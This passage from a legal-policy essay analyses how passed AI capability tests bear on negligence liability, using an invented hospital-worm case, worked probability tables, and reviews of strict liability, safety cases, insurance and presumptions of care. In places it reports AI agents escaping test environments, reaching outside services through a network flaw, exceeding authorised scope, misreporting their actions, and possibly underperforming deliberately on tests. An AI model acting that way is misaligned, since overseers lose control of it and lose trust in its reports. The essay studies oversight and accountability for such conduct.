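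Testability is the easiest factor for the developer to satisfy, because one success by the model would disprove the claim that it can't do something. But the judge would also want to know whether anyone else had tried to disprove the claim, and only people with access to the same version of the model could have.

Peer review and publication help the developer's test less. Researchers have published a lot about testing hacking ability, often without formal peer review, but the developer's own tasks and scaffold are private. The Court did not consider publication essential, since some sound work is too new or too specialised to have been published. The Ninth Circuit excluded the families' experts again when the Bendectin case returned to it in 1995, but it gave credit to research that experts had done independently of a lawsuit. The developer's test predates the lawsuit, which counts in its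 favour, although the developer had a product to sell.

The developer's case is weakest on the known or potential error rate. An expert can calculate the effect of chance, but nobody has measured how often a pass is wrong for other reasons. A court could still accept the evidence, because American courts accepted fingerprint comparison for decades before anyone properly measured its error rate.

The fourth factor is whether standards control how testers run the test. An expert who can show that the developer followed AISI's checklist or the European code is in a decent position. But neither binds an American developer or fixes the number of attempts, so the developer itself chose to run ten attempts.

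General acceptance depends on what the expert wants to tell the jury. Evaluators widely accept that a success shows a model has an ability, but they don't accept that ten failures with a small token budget show it lacks that ability.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Here the data come from one simulated network and one set of settings. A judge would probably let the expert describe the ten attempts and explain what they suggest, but might well forbid the conclusion that the model was incapable of the attack. But trial judges have a lot of discretion, and some would admit that conclusion and let the other side challenge it on cross-examination.

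The hospital's expert has an easier job, at least if the developer kept a copy of the released model. If she can make the model carry out the attack repeatedly, she has shown that it can. She should use only methods that existed at the time of the release, or the developer will reply that it couldn't have found what she found.

Even if the judge excludes the developer's expert, the jury may still learn about the pass from the manager, who can testify that the company ran the test and believed the result. Jurors could then consider the pass as evidence of how the company behaved, but not as evidence that the model was harmless. They may find that distinction hard to keep in mind. But because negligence is about conduct, this limited use may help the developer most.

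State courts have their own rules, and those in New York and Illinois still look mainly at whether a new scientific method is generally accepted, which weakens the developer's broader claim. In England, a judge normally decides a negligence case without a jury and admits the expert evidence that the case reasonably requires. Each expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. An English judge would be more likely to hear the full evidence about the ten attempts and then give it little weight.

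### What a careful developer would have done

The hospital's lawyer only needs to identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken and the developer skipped, not describe an ideal evaluation. The engineer proposed such a precaution. The proposal was specific and affordable, and it reached the right person before the release.

The developer could reply that engineers propose many tests and no company can run them all. That would be a good answer if its records showed that somebody had compared this proposal with other uses of the same staff and money. Meeting a launch date would be a poor reason to skip the test. If the developer makes the second test routine after the attack, Rule 407 bars the hospital from using that change to prove negligence, but lets the hospital use it to rebut a claim that the test wasn't feasible.

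The developer's private knowledge may influence the jury more than anything else. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. The car had caught fire after being hit from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford knew from its own crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The invented developer knew less than Ford did, since its model had failed the test, but its logs recorded attempts that ended while the model was still making progress, and its engineer had explained why that mattered.

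So the hospital's case is stronger because the engineer looked for a problem. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Courts can partly counter this by holding a company responsible for what it should have known. A developer then can't escape liability by declining to read its own logs, but if nobody runs the test, there are no logs to read.

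In England, the hospital might lose before a court considered any of this, because English law generally imposes no duty to prevent a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. There are exceptions for some defendants who create the danger, but the courts haven't decided whether a developer does so by releasing a model. If there is a duty and the court treats model testing as a professional skill, the developer could invoke the *Bolam* rule, under which professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. A judge can still reject a practice that has no logical basis, and ending a test while the model is still making progress might be such a practice.

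### What the second test was worth

All the inputs in this calculation are stipulated. They aren't estimates for any real model.

Before the test, there is a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, it succeeds in 20% of attempts, so it would fail all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. A model without the ability always fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

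chance of ability after the pass = (0.3 × 0.107) / (0.3 × 0.107 + 0.7) ≈ 4.4%

The ten failures have therefore reduced the chance from 30% to about 4%, provided that the test worked. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that the test would show nothing whatever the model's ability, perhaps because of the small token budget or because the model held back. A capable model would then fail all ten attempts with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.107, or about 46.4%, and the result is

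(0.3 × 0.464) / (0.3 × 0.464 + 0.7) ≈ 16.6%

Suppose there is a 1% chance that, if the ability exists, somebody will use it to do $1 billion of harm. The expected loss after the pass is 16.6% of 1% of $1 billion, or $1.66 million. A sound second test, also of ten attempts, would reveal an existing ability 89.3% of the time, and the developer would then add safeguards that prevent the harm. The test would cost $0.5 million and avoid about $1.48 million of expected loss, so the developer breached its duty under the Hand formula by skipping it.

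Small changes to the inputs can reverse that answer:

| What changes | Chance of ability after the pass | Expected loss that the second test avoids | Was skipping it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6% | $1.48 million | Yes |
| The first test was certainly sound | 4.4% | $0.39 million | No |
| The chance that the first test shows nothing is 20% | 10.9% | $0.97 million | Yes |
| The first test had 50 attempts | 14.6% | $1.31 million | Yes |
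| The chance of ability before testing was 10% | 4.9% | $0.44 million | No |
| A capable model succeeds in only 5% of attempts | 24.6% | $0.99 million | Yes |
| The chance of harm is 0.1% | 16.6% | $0.15 million | No |
| The second test has the same flaw as the first | 16.6% | $0.21 million | No |

Although a developer can do little about the chance that criminals will misuse its model, it can do a lot to make its first test sound. If that test were certain to be sound, the developer could reasonably stop there. But even a 3.5% chance that the first test showed nothing would justify spending $0.5 million on the second.

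Repeating a flawed test adds little evidence and isn't worth the money. Fifty failures instead of ten only reduce the chance that the model has the ability from 16.6% to 14.6%, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the test didn't work. The engineer's proposal was valuable because it changed the token budget and the scaffold and added training.

The table leaves out the cost of the safeguards, which the developer would have to add about 15% of the time. The second test would not be worth running if adding them cost more than $6.6 million, including the trouble for honest security researchers whose questions the safeguards would block.

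The hospital must also prove causation. With the original inputs, the second test would have revealed the ability 89% of the time. The hospital can therefore argue that the test would probably have prevented the attack, as long as the safeguards would have stopped this criminal and he couldn't have used another model. But if a capable model succeeds in only 5% of attempts, ten attempts would have revealed the ability 40% of the time. The developer was still careless in skipping the test, but the hospital would lose because the test probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The hospital would have to argue for a test of at least 14 attempts, which would have revealed the ability slightly more than half the time.

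### Why juries rarely see such figures

American judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, without giving them a formula. An expert would also struggle to supply the numbers for one. No data support the 30%, the 40% or the 1%, so a judge could exclude testimony that relies on them under Rule 702.

Courts have good reason to be wary of probability arguments. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied together the supposed frequencies of features such as a blonde ponytail and a yellow car, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match the robbers. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because no evidence supported the individual frequencies. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal criticised the use of Bayes' rule before juries in a case that depended on DNA evidence.

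Jurors will also know that the attack happened. The developer faced a small chance of a terrible loss, but once the loss has occurred, it is hard to see how small the chance was.

The calculation is more useful to people who make decisions before a trial, such as a company lawyer considering whether to pay for another test, or two sides negotiating a settlement. They can see that the 40% is worth arguing about. Experts can help by examining whether the success curve had flattened, whether a model known to be capable succeeded in the same set-up, and whether anyone trained the tested model on a correct demonstration.

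### Whether relying on the pass was reasonable

Courts judge care by what was feasible at the time, and a developer can argue that a capability evaluation was among the best precautions available. Van der Merwe and colleagues list such evaluations, along with safeguards against misuse, as precautions that frontier AI companies can take. A developer can also point out that failed tests do stop product releases.

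In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

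That decision is good evidence that a company can take its own tests seriously even when that means cancelling a launch. It is less helpful to the developer in the example, because both evaluations concerned the model's conduct rather than its ability to do something dangerous, and a test that catches one bad model may miss others. The hospital could even cite the decision, arguing that if OpenAI could cancel a major release a few weeks beforehand, another company could have delayed one for a second test.

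The hospital would add that the weaknesses of these tests are public knowledge. By late 2026, developers could read in AISI's publications that hacking scores keep rising with the token budget. Relying on ten short attempts without checking for that was a choice to accept a known risk. On the invented facts, the hospital has the better argument, mainly because of the logs and the engineer's proposal. If the success curve had been flat and a capable model had completed the attack in the same set-up, there would have been much less chance that the test was uninformative, and a jury could easily have found the developer careful.

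### Whether fault should matter at all

Under strict liability, the hospital would not need to prove any of this. Porcaro compares advanced AI to dynamite, which can send debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes care, and suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss. He concedes that courts might not accept this argument, because judges have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. The hospital could meet that objection because the worm destroyed equipment, but the victim of a pure data breach might not. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

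Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article with van der Merwe, defends negligence. He argues that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, since no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. He acknowledges that most scholars of AI liability have favoured other approaches. Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, for example, support strict liability for at least some harms from AI. Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to systems that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe, so a developer would gain nothing from passing its own test.

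Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because many of a useful model's benefits go to people other than its developer. A developer that must pay for all the harm may withhold abilities that would have done more good than harm. Negligence law can take those benefits into account. He also argues that product liability, which is partly strict, may not cover a developer's internal use of a model, the theft of a model or many open-weight releases.

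In the worked example, a developer under strict liability would expect to save $1.48 million in damages by running the second test, so it would run it voluntarily. No court would have to estimate the 40%, which the developer is better placed than a jury to estimate. But the developer would also have to pay when both tests missed the ability, even though nobody could fault its testing. This adds about $0.18 million in expected damages, a small amount here that would be much larger for a model with many useful but easily misused abilities.

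Strict liability also works badly if the developer can't pay. A firm with only $200 million to lose would expect the second test to save it about $0.3 million in damages, so it would skip the test. A developer worth many billions would run it, but some possible harms exceed what even that developer could pay. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Negligence has the same problem because it also relies on the developer being able to pay damages.

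Ramakrishnan would let an injured party take a negligence claim to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a human, or that clearly fell short of legitimate safety expectations. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. This rule would suit the Hugging Face breach, where agents attacked the company without being instructed to, better than the worm, where the model did what a criminal wanted. Where the rule applied, the developer could use a well-documented pass as part of its defense, but a bare score would probably not be enough.

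### The proceedings under way

The courts now hearing AI safety cases may not decide how much weight a passed test deserves. Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Many concern conversations that allegedly led to suicide or violence. A federal judge in Florida let one such case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided it.

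Negligence also requires an injury. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considers whether anyone can sue over a disaster that has not happened yet. The latest government and nonprofit suits mostly avoid the problem by relying on consumer-protection, unfair-competition and nuisance law.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September, the state's attorney general asked a circuit court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's development, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) explains that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The request was still pending in mid-November.

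On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it had added protections for younger users and would work with the states on policy.

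California's suit of 16 November bears most directly on testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's further claim that the company did not cooperate with its investigation. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If it does, the internal records could help later claimants the way the engineer's proposal helps the hospital.

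Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a court to bar the development or deployment of more capable systems and to stop AI systems from directing research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Their complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings of catastrophe, which help show whether harm was foreseeable but not whether any particular test was careless. California's unfair-competition law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which could end the case early. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

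Regulators are asking for records too. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of an investigation into possible harm to consumers. The EU's AI Office has asked both companies for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

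These cases create a separate risk for a developer that advertises a pass. If the developer tells customers that its model is safe because it passed, while its own engineers doubt the test, the statement may be misleading even though the score is accurate. The developer could then face penalties under consumer law without anyone having to show that the model caused a catastrophe.

Developers also face an antitrust suit from AI users in Florida and California, who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Agreeing on a minimum testing standard is different from agreeing to slow down, but a cautious company lawyer may want a regulator's approval before rivals settle on a standard.

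## Choose a legal duty that the tests can support

Legislators have at least seven designs to choose from, and some ask much more of the tests than others:

| Design | What the tests must be good enough to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and publish | Catch some dangerous models | Developers make vague promises |
| Duty to test to the state of the art | Let experts agree on the best current methods | The standard falls behind, or developers write it themselves |
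| Safety case | Support one claim among several | Developers argue for the conclusion they want |
| Review by a licensed outside body | Lead different reviewers to similar answers | Developers look for a lenient reviewer |
| Strict liability with insurance | Show an insurer which models are riskier | Losses may exceed what anyone can pay |
| Presumption of care | Be right about nearly all models that pass | Injured people may lack the evidence to rebut it |
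| Full safe harbour | Be right about every model, including future ones | Nobody can correct a false pass |

### Requiring tests without rewarding a pass

A duty to test and publish is the easiest to justify, because even a mediocre test is worth running if passing it gives the developer no legal benefit. California chose this approach, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that its lawmakers deliberately played down liability.

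The drawback is that developers promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The study graded written commitments, so a company may test much better than it promises, but a regulator enforcing its framework can hold it only to those commitments.

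A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new science, which is a good argument for Europe's requirement that evaluations match the state of the art.

To apply that duty, somebody must say what the state of the art is. A standards body could publish a dated list of methods, and the statute could refer to the latest version. Private bodies have done similar work before. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). OpenAI now wants to develop voluntary standards with other frontier laboratories, with or without government support. Their expertise would help, but developers who write a standard alone will tend to require only what they already do.

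The body would also have to revise its list often. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. Hacking tasks need tokens roughly in proportion to their length, so a budget just large enough for the longest tasks models can do today may be an eighth of what the longest tasks will need a year from now. A list revised every two years would be useless for most of that time. To cover the gaps between revisions, a statute could also hold developers to any practical method that had been public for, say, six months before the release.

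Current tests can support this duty fairly well. To enforce it, a court could use records and expert testimony to decide whether the developer used known methods, without having to decide whether passing the tests proved the model harmless.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Developers of other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power plants, already write them. The developer in the hospital example could have built one as follows.

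It would start with a specific claim, such as "offering this model through our own service does not create an unacceptable risk of a worm that disables hospitals", and define "unacceptable". It would then split the claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and write down in advance what would prove each one wrong:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't complete an attack on a hospital network | A passed evaluation with a flat success curve | A success by another tester with a different scaffold |
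| If it can, filters stop most people from getting that help | Specialists' attempts to get round the filters | A new way round them that spreads online |
| Staff find and cut off people who get past the filters | Test accounts that behave like attackers, and the time staff took to close them | Attackers who split the work among many accounts |
| If an attack begins, the developer can limit the damage | Timed drills in shutting off access and warning hospitals | A drill that takes longer than a worm needs to spread |

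Finally, someone who did not write the case tries to find flaws in it, and the developer reopens it whenever an event in the last column occurs.

With invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that the pass is wrong, a 10% chance that a determined attacker gets past the filters, and a 20% chance that staff then miss him. If these failures are independent, the chance that he gets the help he needs without anyone noticing is

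0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1%

If the pass is wrong, the chance rises to 2%. A developer that had relied on the pass alone would have nothing else to stop him. The 0.1% figure also assumes that the filters and the staff fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If the staff depend on the same software as the filters, they will miss everyone the filters missed, and the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A reviewer should look for shared weaknesses like this before arguing about any single number.

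OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, it describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI relies on four layers: the model's alignment, containment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training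 or hold back the release.

An incident at OpenAI shows why each claim needs separate evidence. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI notices escapes but poor evidence that it can end them quickly. OpenAI now has a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the system doesn't speed up the decision to give that order.

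The company writes its own safety case, and its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the decisions. Such a developer may collect evidence to support a release it already wants. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Good outside reviewers can find the weak step in a safety case, as they did with Google DeepMind's scheming argument, but this takes months of specialist work. If a statute required safety cases without funding that kind of review, developers would mostly produce long, poorly checked documents.

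Even an unconvincing safety case would help a court, because it records what the developer believed about each safeguard before the harm. The hospital's lawyer could use that record to focus on the claim that proved wrong.

### Outside reviewers and insurers

Many reformers would hand the review to licensed private bodies. The government would set safety outcomes, and these bodies would compete to certify that developers meet them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who prefers "private governance" and now works at OpenAI. OpenAI has announced support for two related California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

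Weil objects that a reviewer that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and that the threat of losing its licence may not outweigh that reason. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk.

Insurance fits well with strict liability. Passing an evaluation then doesn't affect the developer's liability, but the insurer can use the result to set a price. Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores in pricing because there are few past claims to learn from, and old claims are a poor guide to new models. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of harm and puts the chance of a total loss at 1% a year. It must charge at least $10 million a year. If better testing and safeguards halve the risk, it can charge $5 million less, but it has a strong incentive to refuse the discount if the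 test was weak. For pricing, the tests only have to sort models roughly by risk, which is much easier than proving that a model is harmless.

But the 1% would be a guess, and one defect could produce claims across the economy at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle the most extreme risks and suggests catastrophe bonds as a supplement. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The Washington think tank CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses beyond what the private market can absorb. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also proposes that governments license outside verifiers, whose reports insurers could use. This is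 sensible because an insurer needs somebody competent to examine the model, and a verifier's report is more believable if an insurer stands to lose money when it is wrong.

The rules for American nuclear plants are a complete version of the scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI developers, like the operators of those plants, should carry compulsory insurance and be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap. The developer alone would be liable, and the cap would make the risk insurable. The public or the victims would bear any losses above the cap.

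### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It argues that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements between lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

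Each developer would pay premiums into a common fund, or mutual, that would pay for harm caused by any member's model. If five members shared losses equally, a $1 billion claim against one would cost each of them $200 million, so every member would have a reason to care how well its rivals test. The mutual would enforce testing standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a fire insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from fireproofing that no single homeowner would pay for. A mutual would gain from safety research in the same way.

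Nuclear utilities already have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an institute through which the industry polices itself. Many of the largest American law firms also insure themselves through mutuals, even though they compete fiercely with each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to their mutual, as nuclear companies do, so that it wouldn't have to compete with them for scarce experts. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a law that would push developers toward forming a mutual by making them share liability for losses that one of them couldn't pay.

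The members would, however, all like low premiums and undemanding tests. A regulator would have to make the mutual hold enough money to pay large claims, which would limit how far it could underprice the risk. A fund with five members would also spread a catastrophic loss much less widely than one with fifty, and rivals would hesitate to show one another their transcripts. Because of antitrust law, developers would also want a statute that clearly allowed a joint insurer to set conditions. The three proposers work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger insurance market. These problems don't rule out the proposal, but a mutual would be safer as an addition to outside review than as a replacement for it.

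### Whether testing should earn legal protection

None of the designs so far lets a careless developer escape liability just because its model passed the tests. The argument for allowing this is that ordinary negligence law can punish a company for looking for risks, as it did when the hospital used the engineer's proposal as evidence.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If the developer doesn't investigate, the victims have a 20% chance of proving negligence. A test costing $0.5 million would lead to safeguards that halve the risk, but it would also leave awkward, inconclusive records that raise the chance of proof to 60%. Ignoring the cost of the safeguards, the developer's position is:

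| Choice and legal rule | Chance of harm | Chance of proof | Expected damages plus cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, ordinary negligence | 1% | 20% | $2 million |
| Test, ordinary negligence | 0.5% | 60% | $3.5 million |
| Test, with a presumption of care | 0.5% | 20% | $1.5 million |
| No test, where skipping it is itself careless | 1% | 70% | $7 million |

A developer that cared only about money would skip the test under ordinary negligence law, even though the test would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A presumption of care would solve this problem.

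Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary law. They argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure, and cite supporting research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. This is plausible if the results are reassuring or the developer acts on them fully, but less so if they are ambiguous, as AI evaluation results often are.

The last row of the table shows that a legal duty to test also solves the problem without giving anyone legal protection, but only for tests that the statute or the standards body has thought of. An engineer who tries a new test still creates evidence. A presumption could help there, and so could narrower measures. Trout and colleagues suggest an anonymised government database of AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Companies could report near misses to it without getting any protection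 for the release itself.

But the law could also lock in a weak test. If it fixes the token budget, the scaffold or the list of threats, a more capable model can keep passing because the test never lets it show its dangerous capabilities. If models only outgrew the test's tasks, they would fail it, and the public would be no worse off. Developers whose releases depended on the old test would lobby to keep it. Ziosi and co-authors warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but also that waiting leaves society exposed.

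That danger rules out a full safe harbour based on present tests. If a legislature wants to give developers certainty about their worst losses, Kierans and colleagues point to a better option, which is to cap damages for certified developers, as is done for nuclear operators. Victims would still receive some compensation if a dangerous model had wrongly passed the tests.

A rebuttable presumption is easier to defend because a court can still hear evidence that the test was poor. It should cover only the kind of harm the developer tested for. A legislature should also delay it until evaluators have shown in blind trials that they are reliable.

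### A checklist for a conditional presumption

A drafter could let a developer claim the presumption only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer names the expected attacker before testing and reports the whole curve of success against token budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the presumption covers only attackers who couldn't have afforded more.
2. Testers use a version of the model without refusal training, train it on correct demonstrations of the tasks, and count the higher score. The presumption doesn't cover tasks for which nobody wrote a demonstration.
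3. An outside body writes some of the tasks, keeps them private, and replaces them after each round. It reports the scores on public and private tasks separately.
4. A second laboratory, which the developer doesn't choose, runs the evaluation with its own scaffold. The model must pass in both laboratories.
5. The developer keeps the transcripts of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, along with the scaffold and copies of the tested and released models. It keeps them for as long as anyone can sue, and gives the injured party's experts access under a protective order.
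6. The developer retests after further training, new tools or looser safeguards, and every six months in any case, because attackers' methods improve even when the model stays the same. Harm that follows a missed retest gets no presumption.
7. The developer loses the presumption if it concealed a reason to doubt the result from the second laboratory. The drafter should penalise concealment and not mere knowledge, or developers will again be better off not looking. In the hospital example, the company could have kept this protection by sending the laboratory the engineer's proposal, together with its reasons for rejecting it.
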